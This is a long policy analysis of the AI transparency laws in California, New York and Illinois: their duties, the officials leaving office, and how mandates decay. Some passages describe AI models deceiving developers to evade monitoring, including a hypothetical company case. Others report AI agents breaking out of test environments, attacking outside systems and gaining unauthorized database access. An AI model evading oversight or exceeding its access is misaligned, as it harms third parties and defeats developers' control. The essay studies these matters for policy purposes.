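# Whether AI transparency laws outlast the officials who championed them

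## What the disclosure laws require and which of their champions are leaving

AI transparency laws, or transparency mandates, require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office how they manage the models' dangers and when something has gone badly wrong. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since 2025. The champions of these laws are the officials who wrote them, signed them or put political effort into them. Several are now leaving the offices they held when they pushed the laws through.

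In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 (law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). On 29 September 2025 he signed state Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53, the present law, which is less strict than the vetoed bill (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

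Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since used it as one. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version was a chapter amendment, a follow-up law containing changes that a New York governor and legislature agree on around the time of the original signing. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The three laws share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and whole paragraphs match word for word.

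### What the three laws share

All three laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They don't cover a business that only licenses someone else's model or builds a product on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A frontier developer is considered large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

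The laws target catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

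Every large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits these risks. The statutes list ten topics the framework must cover, including the company's capability thresholds, its security for unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. The company decides where to set the thresholds, and the law then obliges it to "write, implement, comply with" its own framework. A company can therefore limit its obligations under the framework by promising little. It can also change its promises if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The requirement builds on an existing voluntary practice that some companies followed better than others, according to the California legislature's findings in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute.

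Developers must publish a second document, the transparency report, whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only seven items, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The "system cards" that AI companies already publish with new models meet the requirement if they contain the required items. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

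Developers give other information to the state in confidence. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

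The table follows the enacted texts: the archive copy of SB 53, the final RAISE Act as the New York State Senate publishes it, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); extra duties for large ones (revenue above $500 million) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at the state's colleges exempt | Same thresholds |
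| Published | Framework (large developers only), reviewed yearly; transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form; also a summary of audit findings and a redacted audit report |
| Reported confidentially | Critical safety incidents; from large developers, summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set | Same, but the state office must agree to another schedule | Same as New York |
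| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Registration (large developers) | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the state's costs | Disclosure statement, renewed at least yearly, and a share of the state's costs |
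| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement | Same as New York |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
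| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office imposes the daily penalty | Attorney General; the agency imposes the daily penalty |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The audit is Illinois's largest addition to the California model, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles it out as the step that takes Illinois beyond California and New York. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. California and New York require a developer only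 to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to check its risk work.

The New York act adds administrative powers, letting its office write rules and consider asking for more reporting than the statute does. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power, except to decide which federal rules can substitute for the state's incident reporting. But the New York act has no whistleblower section, while California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities.

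The laws also impose duties on the states. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by the same date on whether the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold, still cover the right companies. New York's first yearly report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

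### One company in three states

A company with customers in all three states would be a large frontier developer in each if it had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and released a model trained with 3 x 10^26 operations on 1 March 2027. The model would be at three times the computing threshold, and the revenue at four times the financial one.

In California, the company must already have its framework on its website, since SB 53 gives large developers no grace period. It must publish the full transparency report on or before 1 March. If it has assessed catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, unless it has notified the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

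New York requires the same framework and the same report, and one copy of each on the company's website could serve both states. But the company must also keep a current disclosure statement on file with the office in the Department of Financial Services, giving its business names, addresses, contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Without one, it may not develop, deploy or operate the model in New York, so it must file before it trains or runs the model there, even if the release comes later. It must also pay its share of the office's operating costs.

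Illinois requires a similar statement, and a fee, from 1 January 2027. The Illinois act sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so on a literal reading the report is due on 1 March 2027. But three of the report's four risk summaries refer to a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This mismatch will make little difference to a company that has already written a framework for California. The company must hire its first auditor during 2028.

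Suppose a company's engineers find good evidence at 9 a.m. on 10 May 2027 that its model has been deceiving them to get round their monitoring, in a way that meets the statutory definition. The company must report this to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on 13 May and to California by 25 May. If the engineers also see an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority in each state by 9 a.m. on 11 May.

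The fines are small relative to revenue. A first violation would cost the company at most $1 million in any of the three states, or 0.05% of a year's revenue, and a whole year without a disclosure statement would add $365,000 in daily penalties. If its revenue were $300 million, the company would still owe the short transparency report and the incident reports, but it would face no civil penalty for omitting them, because the penalty clauses for those duties in all three statutes cover only large developers. Publicity, the risk of being caught in a false statement and an Attorney General willing to sue all seem likelier than the size of the fine to be the main reason companies comply. Whether an Attorney General is willing to sue depends on who holds the office.

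### The champions in December 2026

California is losing both of its champions. Newsom's second term ends in January 2027, and the state constitution bars him from a third. Wiener won the House seat of the retiring Nancy Pelosi, and his opponent, Connie Chan, conceded on 4 November, before the Associated Press had called the race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*. Once the new Congress takes office on 3 January, he can no longer introduce a bill to repair SB 53, though he will have a vote on any federal act that would displace it.

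In New York, the governor who negotiated the law's final text will still be in office when it takes effect. Hochul won a second full term on 3 November, as WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026) reported. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Assemblymember Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes as the bill's sponsors. Bores ran for Congress on AI safety and lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that Hochul endorsed Lasher, her former director of policy, rather than her fellow champion of the law. Bores has probably given up his Assembly seat too, since its term ends with the year and its primary fell on the same day as the one he lost, but his departure is unconfirmed. Gounardes's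 Senate seat was on the ballot in November, and his result is also unconfirmed.

Pritzker is staying for now. He won a third term as governor of Illinois with 59% of the vote and did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether he would serve all four years, according to CBS News' *Gov. Pritzker thanks supporters after winning third term*. CBS News' *Day after winning 3rd term as Illinois governor* (2026) describes him as widely considered a likely presidential candidate for 2028. If he ran and won, he would leave office in January 2029, halfway through the term and with the first round of audits barely finished. His lieutenant governor, Christian Mitchell, would take over.

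California is the nearest thing to a clean test of what happens to these duties when their champions leave. Its law is the oldest of the three and the only one already in force, and its author and signer leave their posts within days of each other, just as the state's own first reports fall due. On paper, a developer that owed a transparency report in December will still owe one in February, because SB 53 has no expiry date and gives neither man a role, except that the governor receives copies of certain reports. But someone has to read the incident reports, notice when one is missing, update the 10^26 threshold before it becomes meaningless, and object when a later bill trims the duties. Until now, California has had a governor and a senator with their names on the law and a reason to care about this work.

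## How to judge whether a mandate has lasted

A mandate's durability has three parts, legal force, observance and usefulness, and each needs its own test. A statute can stay in a state's code for decades after companies have stopped obeying it and officials have stopped checking. SB 53 will very probably still be law in February 2027, a month after Newsom and Wiener leave office, but that will be only weak evidence that it has lasted.

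A mandate keeps its legal force as long as its duties still bind the developers it was meant to cover. Anyone can check this by reading the current text. Observance means that developers file what they owe on time and the state acts when they don't. This is harder to check because much of the filing under SB 53 is confidential. An outsider can see whether a new model came with a transparency report, but not whether a developer failed to report a critical safety incident. Usefulness, the reason for having a mandate at all, means that people who read the disclosures learn something new about a company's risks. It is the hardest of the three to measure.

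A mandate can pass any of these tests and fail the others. A developer may file every required document on time without disclosing anything useful. Some disclosure might continue after repeal, since AI companies were publishing system cards before California required such disclosures. If a stricter federal act replaced SB 53, the state law would lose its force, but readers of the disclosures would be better off.

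*What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) offers a test of whether a disclosure law remains useful. It compares fifteen American disclosure policies and calls a system sustainable if it improved over time in three respects: how much of the problem the information covers, how accurate it is, and how much people use it. Corporate financial reporting, mortgage lending disclosure and school report cards had improved in all three. Toxic chemical reporting, nutrition labels and campaign finance disclosure had improved in some, and the reporting of union finances and workplace hazards had barely improved since enactment. This test is stricter than asking whether readers still learn something, and probably too strict for a law that started out well designed, but the same three criteria work equally well for detecting decline. Improvement also doesn't guarantee results.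 The federal terrorist threat reporting system became somewhat more accurate after 2002, but the public hardly changed its behavior in response.

### How mandates fail

Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that later politicians can repeal a new program, amend it, underfund it or expand it beyond what its creators planned. A transparency mandate can also fail even if politicians do nothing.

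Repeal is the easiest failure to see, because a later act removes the duties from the code. It can happen quickly, as when Congress repealed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act in 1989, a year after passing it, even though entitlement programs are among the hardest to repeal (Econlib, *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement*). A legislature can also repeal only part of a law. Illinois, for example, could drop its yearly audit requirement and still have a law much like California's.

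The visible sign of delay is a short bill that replaces a law's effective date with a later one and changes nothing else. New York's and Illinois's laws could both be delayed now because neither has taken effect, and Illinois's audit requirement will remain open to delay until January 2028. One postponement may be sensible if the state office isn't ready. Repeated postponement is more worrying, because nobody has come to rely on a duty that hasn't yet been performed.

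A mandate is diluted when it stays in force but requires less. Some dilution is visible by comparing the old and new texts. For example, a revenue threshold might have risen from $500 million to $5 billion, or an incident deadline from 15 days to 60. Dilution by budget cut doesn't change the statute, and shows up only in appropriations and the number of staff assigned to read the reports. The comparison should start from the law as enacted. SB 53 requires less than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, but that difference isn't dilution, because the vetoed bill never became law. An amendment can also improve a law. Illinois, for example, could fix the mismatch between the start dates of its transparency report and its framework.

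If an Attorney General never sues under a transparency law, it is hard to tell whether the state has stopped enforcing the law or developers are complying with it. A clearer sign that enforcement had lapsed would be a widely used new model released without a transparency report and with no response from the state. Another would be a state neglecting its own duties under the law, for example if California's Office of Emergency Services missed the deadline for its first incident report. A report that listed no incidents would be hard to interpret, because the law defines incidents so narrowly that the true number may well be zero.

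A mandate can become obsolete without anyone deciding to change it. Political scientists call this policy drift, which Galvin and Hacker describe as a change in a policy's outcomes that happens because no one updates its rules to fit new circumstances. The weak point in the three AI laws is the threshold of 10^26 operations. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the laws will still cover the same companies but miss some of those models. A widening gap between the most capable models on the market and the models that developers must report on would suggest that this is happening.

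American financial disclosure went through something similar in the 1960s. Between 1962 and 1969, buyers acquired 22% of the Fortune 500, according to Fung, Graham and Weil. When a separate company made a product line and published accounts, investors could see how profitable the line was. After a merger, the conglomerate combined those figures with the rest of its results, so investors knew less even though Congress hadn't weakened the disclosure rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission eventually had to require product-line data.

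Displacement happens when another law takes over the subject. It's a failure only if the new duty is weaker or never arrives. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) notes, for example, that when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. SB 53 already allows federal incident-reporting rules to displace a small part of its requirements. The larger danger is preemption, in which a federal act removes the state duty and may not replace it.

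The last failure is a filing that meets the formal requirements but contains no useful information. One sign is a framework whose wording hardly changes from year to year while the company's models change a great deal. Others are a risk summary that could describe any company's model, and redactions that remove the results but leave the description of the method. Figures can also be uninformative. Under the toxic pollution law, companies could estimate their releases by several techniques and switch between them without notice, so reported pollution could fall because of a new formula, with no change at the factory. To notice this, a reader would have to compare several years of filings and know something about the methods.

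### What happened to older agencies, programs and laws

The main studies of policy survival all concern the federal government, and none concerns AI. But they cover enough cases to show what usually precedes the end of a policy. Most of them rely on the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

Lewis listed the agencies in the *United States Government Manual* that were created after 1945, leaving out advisory and research bodies among others, and followed them to the end of 1997. By then, 251 of the 426 had ended. Lewis prints this as 62%, but it comes to 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He counted an agency as ended if it vanished with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found only 27 of 421 agencies gone by 1976, which seemed to confirm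 the common belief that government agencies live forever, but Kaufman had missed every agency that was both created and ended between 1923 and 1973. Judging disclosure laws by well-known survivors such as financial reporting would repeat his mistake of leaving out those that didn't last.

An agency's hazard of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. A change of party in the House had no clear effect by itself. For agencies created when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, Lewis estimated that the hazard rose by 236% when the other party controlled both. Such agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years. Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action.

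One of Lewis's minor results is the closest he comes to measuring the loss of a champion. He included a separate term for a new administration, whatever its party. His estimate implies that the hazard rises by about a quarter, but it is too imprecise to rule out chance. A change of person therefore seems to matter less than a change of party.

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) examines federal programs, which are closer to a reporting duty than an agency is. It finds that Congress routinely restructured and ended programs after enacting them, and made significant changes to their funding. Its explanation also rests on turnover. A Congress is most likely to transform, end or cut the programs it inherits when its partisan makeup differs substantially from that of the Congress that enacted them. Restructuring and funding cuts are how a mandate is diluted, and a count of repealed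 laws would miss both.

To study how long laws last, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa took a list of landmark federal acts from 1951 to 2006 and searched a legal database for later repeals. He described the study in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. Divided government in the later period lowered the risk by 25%, and the risk fell a further 20% if the enacting party still had a majority in at least one chamber.

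Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress struck out even one provision, so his estimates look high for long laws. He put the chance that a single two-year Congress would repeal any part of the Affordable Care Act at 52% if Republicans won only the House in 2010, and at 69% if they controlled the whole government after 2012. Much of this risk came from the act's length, which he guessed at 1,300 provisions. SB 53 is far shorter, so it has fewer provisions to repeal.

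Outright repeal of a major law is much rarer. Using old newspapers and reference works, Birkhead and Ragusa found only 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or 1.3 per Congress (*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, 2015), although Ragusa observes in *Undoing Past Policies* that the new majority has a list of laws it wants to repeal after every presidential election. Repeal became more likely as voters removed the enacting coalition from office. It was most likely when a unified party won control after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did in 1995. For that year, their model linked a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity to a 208% rise in the probability of repeal, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). Greater unity made no difference if the majority had already held both chambers for a decade.

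Amendment seems to follow a different pattern. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) asked why Congress soon rewrites some major laws and leaves others alone. The odds of amendment depended on political conditions after enactment, the courts, and the coalition that wrote the law. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions went longer without amendment than those written by diverse coalitions. According to a summary of their later research grant in the Grantome database, Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government.

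Ragusa found nearly the opposite for repeal. In his data, laws passed under divided government were more durable, though this emerged only when he followed them for long enough. The two results can both be right, because a compromise between parties leaves problems that someone will want to fix but also gives both parties a stake in the law and less reason to repeal it. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law along with those that weakened it, so frequent amendment doesn't necessarily mean a law is in decline.

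Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states when the AI laws passed. On the federal evidence, that should protect the laws from early amendment but leave them highly vulnerable if Republicans ever took full control, which looks unlikely in any of the three for some time. The federal findings apply only loosely to the states, however. Most of these measures of turnover depend on party, so they don't count one Democrat replacing another, even if the newcomer has no interest in AI. Congress also has the Senate filibuster, which lets a minority block most repeals, while California's legislature has no such obstacle. The studies provide good evidence that hostile majorities end policies, but much less evidence about the effect of an indifferent governor, who is the likelier problem for SB 53.

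### Ten years of small risks

Small yearly risks add up to a large one over a decade. If a law had a 3% chance of repeal each year, its chance of surviving ten years would be 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. The 3% is only an illustration, but it is plausible. Lewis's 251 endings over roughly 6,500 agency-years come to nearly 4% a year, although agencies aren't laws.

If the risk that the legislature or an agency dilutes the law adds another 10 percentage points a year, the chance that the law stays intact falls to 87% over one year and about 25% over ten. If dilution does not affect the chance of repeal, then out of 100 such laws, about 26 would be gone after a decade, 25 would be intact, and 49 would still be in force but weaker. Someone who checked only whether the laws were still in force would report that three-quarters had lasted. Obsolescence and empty filings would further reduce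 the number of useful laws.

Real risks change over time. In Ragusa's study the risk rose for a decade, and in Lewis's it jumped after elections. If the yearly risk of repeal were 3% in eight quiet years and 10% in two hostile ones, 63% of laws would survive all ten years, compared with 74% if the risk stayed at 3%.

We can't yet learn anything about SB 53 from rates like these, because it has been in force for less than a year, since January 2026. A law facing a 3% yearly risk survives its first year 97% of the time, and one facing a 13% risk survives 87% of the time, so one year of survival does little to distinguish a lower-risk law from a higher-risk one. Ten years would help much more, since the chances of surviving that long are 74% and 25%. SB 53's first year has also been unusually sheltered, with both of its champions still in office. For the next few years, we will learn more from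 whether the law is followed than from whether it survives. Whether California publishes its incident report on time is limited evidence, but we will have it long before anyone can estimate a rate.

### Whether a mandate ought to last

There is a serious objection to treating survival as success, as this section has done so far. The legislators of 2025 knew little about the AI systems of 2035. If their rules are still in force then, companies may be spending money on documents that no longer address the real dangers, and officials may be reading those documents instead of looking at something newer. There is also a democratic objection that voters in 2035 should be able to choose their own rules, and a law designed to resist change makes that harder.

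SB 53 is an ordinary statute that a later legislature can repeal, so it doesn't formally bind future voters as a constitutional provision does. But the legal scholars Levinson and Sachs argue that politicians can get the same result without formal rules, by passing policies that strengthen their allies, weaken their opponents or change how government makes decisions. Illinois's audit requirement could become an example. It will create a group of firms whose income depends on it, and they will have a reason to defend it whether or not anyone learns much from their reports. Large developers that have already paid for compliance staff may also come to like the law if it costs newer rivals more.

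This objection is right about legal force but weaker against durability as a whole. A mandate that has outlived its purpose fails on usefulness, however secure its place in the code, and repealing it would correct a failure. There is also a case for some permanence. According to a companion grant summary on Grantome, much of a law's value to legislators and the public depends on the assumption that it will last. This is truer of disclosure than of most regulation. Readers can learn something about a company from one year's risk assessment, but with five years of them they can see whether it is getting more or less careful. A company that expects repeal next year also has little reason to build good internal reporting. Levinson and Sachs ask how to tell entrenchment from ordinary democratic politics. A reasonable answer here is that a mandate may have defenders, as long as its opponents keep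 a fair chance to defeat them.

Lawmakers can also include a review clause, which requires someone to examine the rules at set times and recommend changes. SB 53 has one, which requires the Department of Technology to advise on the law's definitions. Reviews take staff time and need people who understand the technology. The bigger drawback is that the legislature can ignore the advice, and with Wiener gone it's unclear who would turn a recommendation into a bill. A review also gives every interested party a chance to push for other changes to the law. Fung, Graham and Weil found that companies that bear the cost of disclosure tend to dominate the politics of disclosure rules after the original crisis has faded. A bill to update the threshold could therefore easily end up raising the revenue limit too.

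A sunset date does more to protect later voters, because the law expires unless the legislature renews it. This almost completely answers the democratic complaint, but it also makes the mandate much easier to end. Without a sunset, opponents need a majority to repeal the mandate, and disagreement between the two houses helps it survive. LegBranch reports this pattern for Congress, where repeal was less likely the further apart the House and Senate were. With a sunset, the same disagreement lets the law expire. A mandate that expired every five years and had an 80% chance of renewal each time would have a 64% chance of getting past its second expiry date, before counting any risk of repeal in between. Opponents could also demand a weaker law in return for their votes to renew it.

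A narrower sunset would avoid most of this. The legislature could let the 10^26 threshold expire after a few years, require a state office to set a new one, and leave the reporting duties permanent. Only the part of the law most likely to go out of date would then need renewing. The risk is that the office might lack the expertise to choose a sensible threshold or the will to choose one that companies dislike. The law would also have to specify what happens if the office misses its deadline. Keeping the old threshold until the office sets a new one would be safer than exempting every developer.

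## Drafting with experts and choosing the legal form

How a disclosure law fares after its champions leave may depend partly on who worked out its content and what legal form it takes. California has twice asked outside experts to work out the content, in 2024 and 2026, and Newsom picked the experts both times.

### The 2025 panel

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for a report on governing generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They and 20 other scholars formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of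 ‘Irreversible Harms’*, so it was hard to dismiss the group as a way of reviving the vetoed bill.

The group published a draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked lawmakers to make AI companies disclose risks and vulnerabilities, establish independent evaluation of models, protect whistleblowers, and look into a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The group received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

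Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. They added newer evidence that models could help novices with biological and chemical weapons, sharpened their criticism of thresholds based only on computing power, and put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so the state should let them work out their own safety practices and require them to publish the results. Someone with no commercial stake should then check those results. The group based its case for checking partly on the energy industry, where companies had strong internal evidence of climate change while some of their leaders kept dismissing the projections. Outside assessors could have given policymakers that evidence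 much earlier. The group was careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Its argument applies even to developers with good motives, because they can disclose only what they know and nobody yet understands these models well.

Developers also still had much to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for steps taken to reduce them, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models.

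### What SB 53 kept and what it left out

SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee prepared this analysis for a hearing on 11 September, less than three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The panel had not endorsed any bill, and it often listed what policymakers "could consider", so matching its advice to the statute takes some judgment. The table uses the committee's account of the bill.

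| Subject | The panel's advice in June 2025 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish the risks, the steps against them and how the two relate | Published framework and risk summaries, from large developers | Adopted |
| Security of model weights | Publish how the company protects unreleased weights | A required topic of the framework | Adopted |
| Testing before release | Publish assessments, with the depth of outside testers' access and who paid them | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Narrowed |
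| Sources of training data | Disclose more than existing law requires | Nothing | Left out |
| Use after release | Track adoption across the economy, perhaps through the companies that host models | Nothing | Left out |
| Third-party assessment | Build it up, and protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits | Developers describe their own use of third parties; no audit or protection for researchers | Mostly left out |
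| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers catastrophic dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on safety risks | Narrowed |
| Incident reports | Start narrow, review often, and consider letting the agency widen the criteria; take voluntary reports from users too | Narrow definition, with reports from developers and the public; no power to widen it | Half adopted |
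| Thresholds | Don't rely on computing power alone, and make both the number and the measure easy to change | Computing power, plus revenue for the heavier duties; a state department advises the legislature yearly | Narrowed |

Third-party assessment is the largest loss. The panel called it essential because thousands of outside researchers are willing to test models, far more than any company employs. They also have more varied backgrounds, so they notice different problems, and they don't depend on the developer for their income. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to satisfy opponents after the committee had passed the bill 10–0. Developers still have to describe how they use third parties, but one that used them very little could probably comply by saying so. SB 53 therefore carries out the "trust" half of the panel's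 formula much more fully than the "verify" half, although a whistleblower or the Attorney General could still expose a false statement.

The panel's advice contributed to another weakness. It recommended a tightly defined set of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields had buried useful reports under trivial ones. Lawmakers followed this advice and, late in the process, narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cases of actual harm. A year later, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. Because the law set a high bar for what companies had to report, Newsom then asked his agencies how to extend the reporting duty to such events, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

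But the panel had meant the narrow definition as a starting point. It wanted officials to review the incoming reports regularly and suggested giving them authority to add new kinds of incident. It cited California's data breach notification law, which the legislature has expanded through several amendments as new threats appeared. SB 53 adopted a narrow definition but didn't give the Office of Emergency Services authority to expand it. Even if the office finds that the definition misses something important, it has to wait for the legislature to pass a bill.

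Bommasani and colleagues also proposed judging any threshold by when a company can know whether it crosses it, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on the first test because a company estimates it while budgeting for the run. It does less well on the last because outsiders need information about the company's computing facilities. It is also a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and the number of operations doesn't measure how widely people use the model. The panel therefore thought compute might work best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look.

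SB 53 also filters developers by revenue. The panel was wary of general company-level measures, since a small firm can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. But it accepted them as a way to protect start-ups, which was presumably the California legislators' aim. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with the Department of Technology's yearly advice, which the legislature can ignore.

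### The second panel

Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 gave the state's Government Operations Agency and Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. He wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of their frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. CalMatters pointed out that some of these had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

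Four outsiders advised the agencies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Alondra Nelson had run the White House science office under President Biden. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor, had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University studies how law can govern technical systems. Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, had been the first White House chief digital officer. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was published on 18 November.

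Much of the report goes beyond disclosure. It proposes that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now set for themselves. It also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. These powers over what companies do would make a transparency law part of a wider system of regulation.

The plan would also add substantially to what developers must disclose. Rob Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would have to report any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt. Every quarter they would also report how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin hosts a podcast and is campaigning for the plan, so his praise for it should carry less weight, but other accounts agree with his on the main proposals.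 CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

The November proposals would move the California deadline from 25 May to 9 a.m. on 12 May for the imaginary company whose engineers discover a deceptive model at 9 a.m. on 10 May 2027. The new deadline would fall a day before those in New York and Illinois. A more important change would affect a company that lost control of a model for an afternoon and regained it without harm. SB 53 usually doesn't require that company to report anything, but the proposals would require it to tell the state within two days.

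The audit that lawmakers removed in 2025 also returns in a stronger form. Independent evaluators would test models during training and development as well as at release. They would need a state license, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or lacked technical skill, and officials would see their findings without redactions. The report also suggests considering whether the state, rather than the developer, should assign evaluators to companies. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel a soft pressure to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they want to keep testing. Illinois forbids an auditor to hold a financial interest in the developer but still lets the developer choose the auditor, so it removes only part of that pressure.

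The November report is non-binding advice from an outgoing administration. Legislators return on 7 December and may turn parts of it into bills.

### Does expert drafting help a law last?

There are three main reasons to expect an AI transparency law to last longer if experts help draft it. Experts can establish facts that both supporters and opponents accept, they can protect politicians from the charge of having made up the rules, and they leave a text that other governments can copy.

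The shared facts are probably the weakest of these, at least in AI, because an account of what AI can do goes out of date faster than almost any statute. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues reported that most experts thought models could not carry out long projects on their own, such as several days of programming or research. By November 2026, according to the follow-up report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports.

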